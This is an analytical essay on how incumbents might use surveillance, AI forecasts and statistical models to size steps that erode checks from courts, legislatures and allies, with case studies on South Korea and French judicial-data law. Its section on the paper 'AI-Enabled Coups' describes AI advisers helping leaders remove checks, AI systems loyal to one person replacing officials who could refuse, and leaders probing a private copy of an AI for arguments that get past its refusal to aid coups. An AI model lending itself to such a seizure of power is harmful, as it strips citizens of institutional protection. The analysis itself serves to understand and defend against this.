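Besides reading speeches and newspapers, governments can tap phones, read private messages, trace money and record who meets whom. Private conversations can reveal views that public sources miss. Researchers at the Soufan Centre, a non-profit in New York, gain undercover access to the group chats of organisations that advocate political violence. They told The Economist that they find sentiments there that people rarely express in public.

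Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) argues that digital surveillance helps rulers identify their opponents, and that they then rely more on targeted repression and less on buying general support. Xu found that digital surveillance led to more arrests of political activists in Chinese counties. AI makes such surveillance cheaper because software can now read far more messages than human agents could.

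Private data would help most with the problem Kuran described. A wiretap can uncover the hidden preference of a general who praises the president in public but complains to his brother by phone. Messages could also show who trusts whom, which would help estimate whom a defector might bring along.

East Germany shows both the value of such information and its limits. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in 1989. Anonymous surveys by a state institute in Leipzig also showed young people's attachment to the regime falling steeply in the late 1980s. The leaders had evidence of discontent that wasn't in the public record. They still didn't foresee how quickly the regime would collapse in autumn 1989, and neither did most citizens. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected such a revolution a year before,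 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Surveillance probably makes it easier to identify unhappy allies, but there is much less evidence that it can show when they will act together. It can't reveal decisions that people haven't made yet. An officer may not know whether he would obey an order to fire on a crowd until he receives it and sees what the officers beside him do. Senior allies also know more than ordinary citizens about how the state watches people, and can hold dangerous conversations in places that are harder to monitor. The security chiefs who collect the information are themselves allies whose loyalty the incumbent has to judge.

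### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, the first time a president had done so in more than four decades. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demand it. Opposition parties held 192 seats, so the result of a vote was easy to predict without a model. Yoon could keep martial law in force only if the members were unable to meet or if he ignored their vote, and either way he needed soldiers and officials to obey him.

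Yoon sent troops to the Assembly, but they moved slowly and many seemed reluctant to use force. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and at about one in the morning they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's own People Power Party, whose leader, Han Dong-hoon, had publicly condemned the declaration within an hour. Yoon agreed to lift martial law before dawn.

Several ministers had objected when Yoon told them of his plan shortly before the announcement. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces at the Assembly, later testified that Yoon ordered him to drag legislators out and that he did not do so. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, said he had refused to help arrest politicians. Yoon denied giving such orders and said he only meant to warn the public about the opposition. If that was true, he may have expected the Assembly's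 vote, but he still misjudged what would follow. The Constitutional Court rejected his explanation and unanimously removed him from office in April 2025.

His party's reaction also changed within days, so a forecast based on the first impeachment vote would have been wrong about the second. The first attempt failed on December 7 because nearly all of the party's members boycotted the vote. The opposition needed eight of their votes, and a week later it got at least 12.

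Secrecy was part of Yoon's problem. He confided only in his defence minister and a few commanders, because asking more people would have risked exposing the plan. A president preparing a surprise can't canvass ministers and colonels the way a party whip counts votes on a bill that is already public. A private AI simulation would be less likely to leak the plan, which may be the best argument for using one.

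Such a simulation might have helped Yoon predict the reaction of Han, who had been quarrelling with him in public for months. There would have been far less evidence about Kwak. By his own account, Kwak had learned of the plan two days earlier. He had neither refused to take part nor warned anyone, so Yoon had little reason to doubt that he would obey.

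## How much further could an incumbent go with a better forecast?

Even an imperfect forecast helps an incumbent if it narrows the range where a court's or the generals' response threshold might lie. The incumbent can then leave a smaller safety margin and take a larger step. A simple model illustrates how much larger, but its numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured them for a real court or cabinet.

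### The safety margin

Suppose a single number describes the size of a step, as with the length of an emergency decree, and the incumbent's best guess is that a court would act against anything above 10. The true threshold follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of *s*, which is the forecast error. The threshold then lies within *s* of the best guess about two thirds of the time. A step of size *x* provokes the court if the threshold turns out to be lower than *x*:

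P(reaction) = Φ((x − 10) / s)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Five percent of the curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so an incumbent who accepts a 5% risk can take a step of at most 10 − 1.645*s*. This limit is 3.4 when *s* is 4, 6.7 when *s* is 2 and 8.4 when *s* is 1.

Halving the error, *s*, from 4 to 2 nearly doubles the largest step, while halving it again increases the step by only a quarter. But even the first halving would be hard to achieve, because it cuts the variance, *s*², from 16 to 4. The forecast would have to explain three quarters of the variation the incumbent couldn't predict before. Stiglitz's court model improved on the base rate's Brier score for cases by about a fifth. A Brier score doesn't measure thresholds, but as a rough comparison, cutting the variance by a fifth would lower *s* from 4 to 3.6 and raise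 the largest step from 3.4 to 4.1.

### Risk over many steps

An incumbent who gains power gradually runs the risk again with every step. If each step carries a 5% risk, the chance of getting through 20 steps is 36% (0.95^20). To have a 90% chance of getting through all 20, the incumbent can accept a risk of only about 0.5% per step.

| Forecast error *s* | Largest step at 5% risk | Largest step for a 90% chance over 20 steps |
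|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | None |
| 2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |

With an error of 4, no step is small enough. The bell curve gives a 0.6% chance that the threshold is below zero, in which case the judges would be ready to act against any step.

This also limits how far salami tactics can make up for a poor forecast. Suppose the incumbent wants to gain 60 units in total and can choose how large to make each step.

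| Steps | Chance of gaining all 60, *s* = 4 | Chance of gaining all 60, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 6 | 18% | 79% |
| 20 steps of 3 | 44% | 99.5% |
| 40 steps of 1.5 | 51% | Almost 100% |
| 120 steps of 0.5 | 35% | Almost 100% |

Small steps are almost perfectly safe for an incumbent with the better forecast. With the worse one, dividing a move into smaller steps helps only up to a point, because each extra step gives the court another chance to act, and a very small step is hardly safer than a small one.

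The near-certainties in the table depend on the far end of the bell curve, where forecasters have the least evidence. An incumbent would need about 600 correct forecasts in a row to be reasonably sure that a risk is below 0.5%, and no high court decides that many similar cases. Reactions can also have causes unrelated to a step's size, such as the insult that turned an Indiana senator against Trump's redistricting plan. If each step carries a 2% risk of that kind, the chance of getting through 20 steps is at most 67%, however well the incumbent knows the threshold.

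### Learning by trial

These calculations assume that every step meets a new, independent threshold, as it might if a different panel of judges heard each case. If the threshold is fixed, 20 steps of 6.7 carry a total risk of 5% instead of 64%, because once the first step has passed, others of the same size will pass too. Knowing that a court is consistent can therefore help an incumbent as much as halving the forecast error. For a 90% chance of success, an incumbent with an error of 4 can take steps of 4.9 against a fixed threshold, the same size as an incumbent with an error of 2 could take against thresholds that change every time.

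A fixed threshold also makes the forecast less necessary. An incumbent who starts at 3 and adds 0.5 each time will find a threshold of 10 after about 15 steps and one defeat, without a statistical model. Schelling's wading child learns the same way. Trial steps have an advantage over a model, because they show how the judges actually respond to the measure.

They are also slower, and their results can mislead. A decree may survive because nobody had the right to sue. If judges consider the combined effect of successive decrees, each trial leaves less room for the next. Robert Mugabe's first dismissal of a vice-president was in effect a successful trial, but the second ended his rule. Trials may also move the threshold.

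Above all, the incumbent must be able to survive the defeat that reveals the limit. The Trump administration could withdraw the troops after it lost over the National Guard in Chicago, but President Yoon lost his office after a single attempt to impose martial law. Forecasts are most valuable for steps like Yoon's, where one failure is ruinous, but such steps are rare, so forecasters have few past cases to learn from.

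### When the executive already knows the limit

*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models an executive who can forecast a court's rulings perfectly. The executive repeatedly claims authority over a policy area, on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim the court upholds becomes a permanent precedent, but if the court rejects one, the executive's authority stays at its previous level forever. The judges prefer limited authority in normal times but want the executive to have more in an emergency. Both sides see how serious the current emergency is before the executive makes a claim, so the executive can work out exactly what the judges will accept.

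In this model the executive never loses a case and eventually gains full authority. If a claim is very small, upholding it does the judges almost no harm today, while rejecting it would leave every future executive unable to respond to a severe emergency. Some claim is therefore always small enough for the judges to uphold. They foresee where this leads, but their only means of stopping it is so damaging that they prefer not to use it.

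The judges do resist large claims. Suppose the executive's authority is 0.2, the judges' usual ideal is 0.4, and they give each year half the weight of the year before. If they cared only about the present, they would grant full authority, which is 1, once an emergency raised their ideal above 0.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and 1. Because the grant is permanent, they refuse until their ideal reaches 0.8.

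Howell and colleagues find that the executive's authority would grow to its maximum even if the judges chose its level themselves, so the court's defeat does not depend on perfect foresight. The executive's ability to choose its claims only speeds up that growth. The paper also finds that the judges tolerate smaller increases as authority accumulates, and larger ones when an emergency is more severe, so a forecaster who simply extended the past trend would do badly.

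The result depends on the strong assumptions that judges never reverse a precedent, that some emergencies are severe enough for judges to want the executive to have complete authority, and that no legislature intervenes. When Howell and colleagues let the executive try again with a smaller claim after a rejection, they could no longer prove that the executive always ends up with full authority, although it still does if it is very patient or very impatient. The result does not hold if incumbents are likely enough to lose the next election, because they may then prefer legal limits that will also bind their successors.

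*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) models two parties that can each use legal means, such as redrawing districts, to tilt elections in their favour. Each is restrained mainly by fear that a successor will retaliate, so both hold back if the law gives them equal room to tilt the rules. Suppose a party would gain 3 units by tilting the rules now, but has a 50% chance of losing power to opponents who could then do 10 units of damage. The expected loss is 5, more than the gain, so the party holds back. If the law lets the opponents do only 2 units of damage, the expected loss is 1 and the party goes ahead.

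Helmke and colleagues argue that this kind of asymmetry has grown in the United States. Courts allow districting that weakens urban voters and identification rules that burden poorer voters more, and both groups now mostly support the Democrats. If a governing party has a forecast that a court would uphold its new map, it can expect the move to be legal, but it still faces the threat of revenge. The forecast should therefore change a party's behaviour most where that threat is already weak.

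### Forecasts that restrain

A better forecast doesn't always lead to larger steps. Calfee and Craswell showed why in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that preceded their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In one of their examples, a railroad decides how much to spend on preventing sparks that could set fields on fire. The law requires reasonable care, but the railroad doesn't know what level of risk a court will later consider reasonable.

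This uncertainty affects the railroad in two ways. It may escape liability even if it takes too much risk, which encourages it to spend less. But every extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will hold it liable, which encourages it to spend more. If *x* is the level of risk the railroad chooses, *L(x)* the expected harm and *F(x)* the probability of liability, the balance at the socially best level of risk is:

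[1 − F(x)] L′(x) − F′(x) L(x)

The marks denote rates of change. The railroad takes too much risk if the result is positive and too little if it is negative. The second term is large when a slight breach makes the railroad liable for all the harm, and Calfee and Craswell show that a dislike of risk makes the railroad even more cautious in that case. The term disappears when the railroad pays only for the harm above the legal limit, and uncertainty can then only make the railroad bolder.

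The same distinction applies to an incumbent. Suppose each unit of power that survives is worth 1, and the threshold again has a mean of 10. One court responds to overreach by striking down the whole step, and the defeat costs the incumbent a further 10 in lost authority. Another court removes only the part above the threshold, and the incumbent pays 0.1 for each unit attempted, to cover drafting and legal defence. The most profitable steps are then:

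| Forecast error *s* | Whole step struck down | Only the excess removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a better forecast, an incumbent facing the harsh court goes further and still runs less risk of a reaction, which falls from 14% to 2% as the forecast error shrinks from 4 to 1. An incumbent facing the lenient court deliberately asks for too much, in case the judges turn out to be generous. With a better forecast, the incumbent can see that the extra demands are pointless and reduces them.

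A better forecast also helps the incumbent far more against the harsh court. Eliminating an error of 4 raises the incumbent's average net gain from 3.5 to 10 against the harsh court, but only from 8.3 to 9 against the lenient one. France's Constitutional Council acted like the lenient court in 1982, when it struck down only the compensation terms of the nationalisation plan.

Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why people subject to a vague rule may want clarity even when it doesn't give them more room to act. If they were already choosing the best response to the uncertainty, small adjustments gain them little, while a higher chance of official disapproval harms them a lot. The paper notes that large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if they are clear.

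The evidence is mixed on whether better forecasts would make incumbents more law-abiding. The law review article *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions as well as greater private gains, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A model that predicts rulings could have either effect, since it reduces uncertainty and is itself a kind of legal advice.

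### Staying below a shared threshold

Ministers, agencies and regional allies in an incumbent's camp may each push their own measures, while judges or voters react to the total. The whole camp would then benefit if everyone held back, but each member would rather leave that to the others.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment on a problem of this kind with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold averaging 150 chips, each member lost €15. The paper's theory predicts that groups will cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95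 net cost of a €1 chip.

When the students knew that the threshold was exactly 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. When it could lie anywhere from 145 to 155, four groups contributed enough to be certain of success, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of success. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss. Widening the range to 100 to 200 hardly worsened the results.

If this carries over to politics, a moderately better forecast may leave a divided camp as reckless as before, while a very precise one could persuade its members to hold back. Hurlstone, White and Newell describe an earlier experiment with a similar result in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Reducing the uncertainty by 70% halfway through the game had no effect, but reducing it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss.

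In their own experiment with 750 participants, however, uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions only when the threshold was high. When it was low, groups that didn't know it exactly gave about as much as groups that did. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was more demanding than they had thought. They then contributed more, but their total was not significantly higher than that of groups that had faced a vague but equally demanding threshold from the start. A precise forecast may likewise come too late for a camp that has already gone far. None of this applies to an incumbent who personally controls every step, and students playing for a few euros may behave differently from ministers.

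### Choosing the safest-looking draft

An incumbent with a court model would probably use it to compare many drafts and pick the one with the best forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the bias this creates in decisions generally. Every estimate has some error, and the option that looks best is disproportionately likely to be one whose error was favourable. It therefore tends to turn out worse than expected, even if the estimates are unbiased.

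Suppose an incumbent compares 20 drafts of a decree. A court would tolerate each of them up to a length of 10, but the model's estimates of that threshold have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 13.7 on average. If the incumbent picks that draft and subtracts the usual safety margin of 3.3, the resulting step will average 10.4, which is above the real threshold. The risk of exceeding the threshold is then 64% instead of the intended 5%, the same as the risk of exceeding it at least once in 20 separate steps at 5% each.

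The bias is smaller when the drafts differ more in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen on merit. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment from choosing among three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. The figures in the original paper had shown it falling much faster. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. With 100 equally good drafts, it is about 2.5 standard deviations, and a language model can write 100 drafts in minutes.

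Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the forecaster expected before seeing it. If the drafts' true thresholds vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 2, the correction keeps only a fifth of each estimate's distance from 10, so an estimate of 14 becomes 10.8. To make this correction, the incumbent needs to know how much the true thresholds vary, which is difficult when courts have ruled on few comparable measures. The correction also can't fix an error that all the estimates share, such as a mistaken view of the pivotal judge.

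### Several checks at once

A step succeeds only if every institution or group that could stop it stays passive. Suppose a court, a legislature and a circle of allies each have a threshold averaging 10, and their reactions are independent. To keep the total risk at 5%, the incumbent can accept a risk of only about 1.7% from each. Compared with facing just one of them, the largest step falls from 8.4 to 7.9 when the forecast error is 1, from 6.7 to 5.8 when it is 2, and from 3.4 to 1.5 when it is 4.

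In practice, an incumbent will predict some of these reactions better than others. If the error is 1 for the court, 2 for the legislature and 4 for the allies, the largest safe step is 3.4, almost the same as if the allies were the only check. Even a perfect court forecast wouldn't raise that limit, because a step of 3.4 was already safe in court. Halving the error for the allies would raise it to 6.1. Researchers have made the most measurable progress on predicting courts and legislatures, so their models may be of little help to an incumbent who is mainly unsure how a few generals or ministers will react.

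Reactions aren't independent. If the same scandal would turn judges, legislators and allies against the incumbent, the chance that all of them stay passive is higher than this calculation implies, because the bad outcomes coincide. But one group's reaction can also trigger another's. A step that allies would otherwise have accepted may become unsafe because a court ruling gives a wavering minister a reason to resign.

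### AI advice and seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help leaders seize power, even in established democracies. It says that a head of state with exclusive access to a huge, highly skilled AI workforce could get better advice on winning elections, exploiting legal loopholes and removing checks while keeping plausible deniability. Such advice would naturally include how to size each step to avoid a reaction.

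Davidson and colleagues' argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, persuasion and other relevant fields. In April 2025, they considered this far beyond existing systems, though possible within years. AI has since caught up with the best human forecasters on standard tests. But they offer no experiment showing that AI advice lets a leader go further without provoking a reaction. They infer that it would from what such systems should be able to do, and they assume that opponents wouldn't have equally good ones.

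They also describe a change that could matter more than better forecasts. Rulers depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. In the example with three checks, the ruler would no longer need the cooperation of the allies, who are the least predictable group. Removing them would raise the largest step from 3.4 to 6.7 with no improvement in any forecast.

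AI systems in government could also act as a check if their developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader with powerful AI advisers could search for arguments that such systems would accept, including legal loopholes that human soldiers wouldn't take seriously. A leader with access to a copy of the system could test orders and arguments on it in private without risking a defeat, which isn't possible with a human general.

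To reduce these dangers, they recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties and train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to ban partisan use of official AI. They suggest that such measures could stop an attempt before it begins, because some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. In the step model, an incumbent who insists on a 90% chance of getting through 20 steps never starts when the forecast error is 4, but takes steps of 4.9 when the error is 2.

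## What happens when institutions and opponents know they are being predicted?

The step-size calculations used a fixed response threshold. But judges, legislators and allies may learn about the forecasts, or guess from the incumbent's behaviour that they exist. They can then move the threshold, withhold information that forecasters need, or use forecasts of their own.

### Published forecasts that still come true

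In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast may act in ways that make it false. But two papers from 1954 proved that, under certain conditions, a forecaster can publish a figure that allows for the public's reaction and therefore comes true. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls that sway voters, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's dealt mainly with prices.

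Suppose a court has a 20% chance of striking down a decree if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a low figure, the decree's opponents become alarmed and prepare a stronger case. Suppose the actual chance that the court strikes down the decree is then 0.6 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published chance. Publishing 20% would raise the actual chance to 50%, making the forecast wrong. A published forecast of 40% would be accurate, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

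To find that figure, the forecaster has to know how people will react. The proofs also require a continuous reaction, in which a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose opponents mobilise only if the published risk is below 50%. The actual risk is then 70% after any forecast below 50%, and 30% after any other forecast, so no published figure can match the actual risk.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get around both problems by learning from outcomes and varying the forecast at random. In the last example, the forecaster could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The court would then strike down half of the decrees, so the forecasts would look calibrated to anyone who grouped them together. Perdomo's method can also keep forecasts calibrated within groups of cases, such as those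 in one area of law.

The method needs a lot of data from after the forecaster starts publishing. One part of Perdomo's error bound is:

√((log *m* + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

Here *m* is the number of calibration checks, *δ* the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and *n* the number of outcomes. With one check, a 5% chance of failure and 60 rulings, about as many as the US Supreme Court issues in a year, this part alone is 22 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 1,200 rulings, or 20 years' worth. The actual error could be smaller, but a political forecaster couldn't rely on it being so.

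### A court that tightens its limit

Judges don't have to read a forecast to react to it, because they see the measures that an incumbent designs with its help. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general definition of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. If *θ* stands for a model's settings and *D(θ)* for the cases that arise once people act on the model, its performative risk is:

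PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ)

A model's performative risk is its average error on the cases that its own use produces. An ordinary test measures the error on cases from before anyone used the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the new cases would leave it unchanged, and performatively optimal if no other model would have lower performative risk.

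Suppose the longest emergency decree a court will tolerate is 150 days minus half the length of the decrees it currently sees. Past governments issued decrees of about 60 days, so the threshold was 120 days. An incumbent's model estimates this correctly, and the incumbent starts issuing 120-day decrees. The judges notice that decrees have become longer and lower their threshold to 90 days. The incumbent retrains the model and tries again.

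| Round | Estimated threshold, which the incumbent uses as the length | Threshold once judges see such decrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days | 90 days | Decrees fall |
| 2 | 90 days | 105 days | Decrees stand |
| 3 | 105 days | 97.5 days | Decrees fall |
| 4 | 97.5 days | 101.25 days | Decrees stand |

The estimates settle at a stable 100 days. Because the judges react, the incumbent suffers two early defeats and gets 20 fewer days than first forecast, but its decrees still last 40 days longer than those of past governments. If the judges reacted more strongly, taking off one and a half days for each extra day, the estimates would swing further each time and never settle.

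*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares this kind of problem to a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. An incumbent who knew the judges' rule would choose 100 days immediately and avoid the defeats. But the incumbent can't learn that rule from a record of 60-day decrees, only by issuing longer ones.

### Keeping the forecast secret

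An incumbent will usually keep its forecasts private. Opponents can't mobilize in response to a forecast they haven't seen, so the incumbent doesn't need to find one that would stay accurate after publication. In the last example, however, secrecy makes no difference, because the judges react only to the decrees.

Carefully sized steps can also reveal that someone is forecasting, but only when there are enough of them to form a pattern. Economists infer that taxpayers are responding to a tax threshold when reported incomes cluster just below it. Similarly, if past decrees lasted from 20 to 300 days but the last ten all lasted between 85 and 90, judges could reasonably suspect that the government is aiming at their limit. The government could vary the lengths to hide this, but it would give up some power whenever it chose a shorter decree and take on more risk whenever it chose a longer one.

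An incumbent can publish a forecast to influence the outcome. Perdomo points out that a forecaster can choose predictions to push people towards a particular result rather than to be accurate. A government that advertises a 95% chance of winning in court may persuade some opponents not to sue, whether or not it believes the figure.

### Judges who follow the forecast

A published forecast might also influence the judges. US Chief Justice John Roberts raised this possibility in a public conversation at Rice University on March 17, 2026. Stiglitz reports that Roberts thought ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage."

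Suppose judges would uphold 60% of decrees on their own judgement. A model that always predicts they will uphold is then right 60% of the time. If the judges start following the model in half of all cases, they uphold 80% of decrees, and the model's accuracy rises to 80% even though the model hasn't changed.

Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this influence. In an extreme case, judges strike down decrees exactly as often as the published forecast implies. A forecaster who always publishes 50% is then perfectly calibrated and performatively stable, but has a Brier score of 0.25. Always publishing 0% or 100% would produce a perfect score of 0. Perdomo proves that forecasts can be calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and adds that an observer might think the forecaster is very good. Researchers could detect the influence by showing the forecast to some randomly chosen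 judges and comparing their rulings with those of the rest.

Roberts was describing a worry, and judges could instead rule against a forecast to show their independence. Stiglitz notes that models learn from past rulings, so judges who defer to them may stick to old law. That would favour an incumbent whose steps resemble measures courts have already upheld, but hurt one who needs a precedent overturned, as Trump did when he dismissed the heads of independent agencies.

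### Leaving the test vague

Judges can make their threshold harder to estimate by leaving the legal test vague. If a court rules that emergency decrees may last 90 days, an incumbent knows the limit. If it rules that they may last as long as is "reasonably necessary", the incumbent has to guess, and a cautious one will take smaller steps.

As in the step-size model, uncertainty restrains the incumbent only if overreaching has serious consequences. A court that wants to deter overreach with a vague test therefore needs a severe remedy.

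*The Value of Vagueness* (2008), by Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg, models judges who choose how precisely to write a ruling. Judges may be vague because they don't know which policy will work best and want to leave room for officials who know more. They may also be vague because they expect the government to disobey. A precise order makes disobedience easy to see, which deters a government if the public supports the court. But if the government would disobey anyway, a precise order exposes the court's weakness. A vague ruling can spare the court an open defeat because the government can claim to have obeyed it.

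Vague wording can give an incumbent more room after a ruling, even if it makes the ruling harder to predict. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered states to desegregate schools "with all deliberate speed," and Southern officials used the phrase to justify years of delay. In April 2025 the Court backed an order that the Trump administration "facilitate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's return from El Salvador. The administration argued that it only had to remove obstacles within the United States, and he didn't return until June.

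The vague rule also leaves everyone else uncertain. A police officer enforcing an emergency decree and a shopkeeper whose shop it has closed both need to know whether it is still lawful. Lower courts may also apply a vague test differently, so people's rights could depend on where they live.

### Withholding names and votes

Stiglitz argues that some predictability helps a legal system, because people who can foresee rulings can more easily obey the law and settle disputes. Too much predictability could leave courts with fewer unusual cases in which to rethink old rules, and fewer occasions to explain the law. Stiglitz therefore suggests that courts could adjust how much data they give forecasters, and discusses three ways to do it.

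| Change | What forecasters lose | What it costs others |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the judges later | The names of the judges hearing a case, until shortly before the hearing | Parties have less reason to settle early |
| Unsigned opinions | Evidence of how each judge reasons | The public can't tell who wrote the ruling |
| Unpublished dissents | Individual votes and objections | The public can't see how divided the court was, or why |

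US appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges. According to Stiglitz, the appeals court in Washington announces the panel about two months before the hearing and the Eighth Circuit about one month before. Many other circuits do so one or two weeks ahead, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the hearing. The Washington court chose early disclosure to encourage parties to settle if they drew an unfavourable panel.

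Suppose a court has 12 judges, seven of whom would uphold a decree, and picks three at random to decide the case. Before the court names the three, the decree has a 64% chance of surviving (140 of the 220 possible panels contain at least two of the seven). Once it names them, someone who knows every judge's view can predict the result with certainty.

Late disclosure would therefore make forecasts much worse for parties preparing for a hearing, but it would hardly affect an incumbent choosing a step. The incumbent chooses before anyone has sued, so even the Washington court's early notice comes too late to inform the choice. Random selection of judges already provides most of the protection. At the US Supreme Court, all the Justices hear most cases together, so everyone knows the judges from the start.

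Unsigned opinions limit what a model can learn even when the same judges hear every case. This limit would develop slowly, because forecasters could still use the judges' earlier signed opinions. Stiglitz warns that leaving opinions unsigned could also change the rulings themselves, since some courts adopted the practice to make judges speak as an institution.

Withholding vote counts makes a court's limits even harder to predict. Suppose a court upholds decrees of 30, 60 and 90 days by votes of 9–0, 7–2 and 5–4. An incumbent who knows only that the court upheld all three may try 120 days, but anyone who sees the votes can tell that the limit is close. The published votes on birthright citizenship gave the Trump administration this kind of information.

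Several European courts, including the Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, don't publish dissents. Germany's Constitutional Court didn't until 1971. Secrecy can protect judges, because an incumbent government can't easily punish a judge whose vote it doesn't know. But it also deprives the public of a warning that a court is close to giving way, and later judges of arguments they might adopt.

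France's experience suggests that keeping judges' votes secret doesn't prevent prediction. Its Constitutional Council publishes neither votes nor dissents, yet ministers studied its earlier decisions and trimmed their bills to suit it. An incumbent who only needs to know what the court as a whole will accept can learn a lot from the reasons it gives. Courts could withhold their reasons too, and the US Supreme Court already often issues unexplained orders on its emergency docket. Stiglitz rejects this as a way to limit forecasting because it departs from the norm that judges explain their decisions.

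Heavy use of forecasts may eventually make them less accurate. If parties settle or drop every case with a predictable result, courts produce fewer rulings that can be used to train models. Stiglitz suggests that forecasts might then become so poor that parties misjudge their chances and go to court more often, which would supply new data.

### The French ban on profiling judges

France limited forecasting with a criminal law. A March 2019 reform provided for free online publication of court decisions, normally with the judges' names. It also banned reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

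Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) proposed the ban in *Amendement n° 1425* to prevent rankings of judges, for example by how harshly they sentence or how often they side with women. Some deputies challenged it before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), arguing that better knowledge of judges' decisions would put litigants on a more equal footing, and that the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. The Council upheld it in March 2019. It reasoned that parliament wanted to stop people from profiling judges in ways that could lead to pressure on them or let litigants choose courts strategically, and that the ban didn't discriminate unjustifiably between litigants.

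The ban covers predictions based on judges' identities, so forecasters can still predict outcomes from the facts of a case and the law. Its effect on accuracy may be small. The blogger pommedeterresautee, who gave evidence to an official inquiry before the reform, writes in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that judges' names added nothing to the kind of analysis done at SupraLegem, a French legal-data project. That may not hold for courts where the outcome depends heavily on which judges hear the case.

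Judges have since asked for more protection. In May 2025 the judges' union USM (2025) complained that, despite the ban, people could still build statistical models from the published names. Such a model might label a presiding judge lenient or severe even though the judge decides with colleagues who change at almost every hearing.

Two months later, a working group set up by the justice minister almost unanimously recommended removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from published decisions, mainly because of insults and threats against judges. *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025) also proposed keeping the 2019 offence and letting companies and researchers pay for fuller versions under agreements with the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court.

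In March 2026, the government included the removal of names in a criminal justice bill, the *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (Sénat). Deputies from opposite ends of the National Assembly objected. *Amendement n° 387* (Assemblée nationale), from the right, argued that judges act in the name of the French people. *Amendement n° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026), from the left, warned that wealthy private organisations could keep or rebuild their own databases while citizens and independent researchers lost access.

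The Assembly deleted the article. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, 2026) records that negotiators from both houses agreed on July 8 to leave it out, although the three rapporteurs supported the idea. The Senate approved the compromise the next day (Public Sénat, *Le Parlement adopte définitivement le projet de loi sur la justice criminelle*). The names therefore stay in published decisions unless publishing them would endanger someone's safety or privacy, and the 2019 ban remains in force.

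### Would the ban bind a government?

The French law contains no explicit exception for the state, so a ministry that built a model from judges' names in published rulings might break it. But the Constitutional Council described the ban as applying to names in decisions that courts publish electronically, and a government also has its own files on the many lawsuits it is party to. French law also generally uses "reuse" to mean using public information for something other than the public task an authority produced it for, so a ministry could argue that its internal work isn't reuse.

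The state also evaluates judges lawfully. USM's *Guide de l'évaluation de l'activité professionnelle des magistrats* (2024) quotes a law that requires an assessment of every judge's work every two years, after the judge has summarized it in writing and met the head of the court. The resulting files exist to manage careers, and using them to predict rulings could break other rules on personal data. Still, they contain information that no journalist or opposition party could obtain.

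The ban would also be hard to enforce. A company that sells rankings of judges has to advertise them, but a ministry could run a model without telling anyone, so in practice the ban probably restricts the government's critics more than the government.

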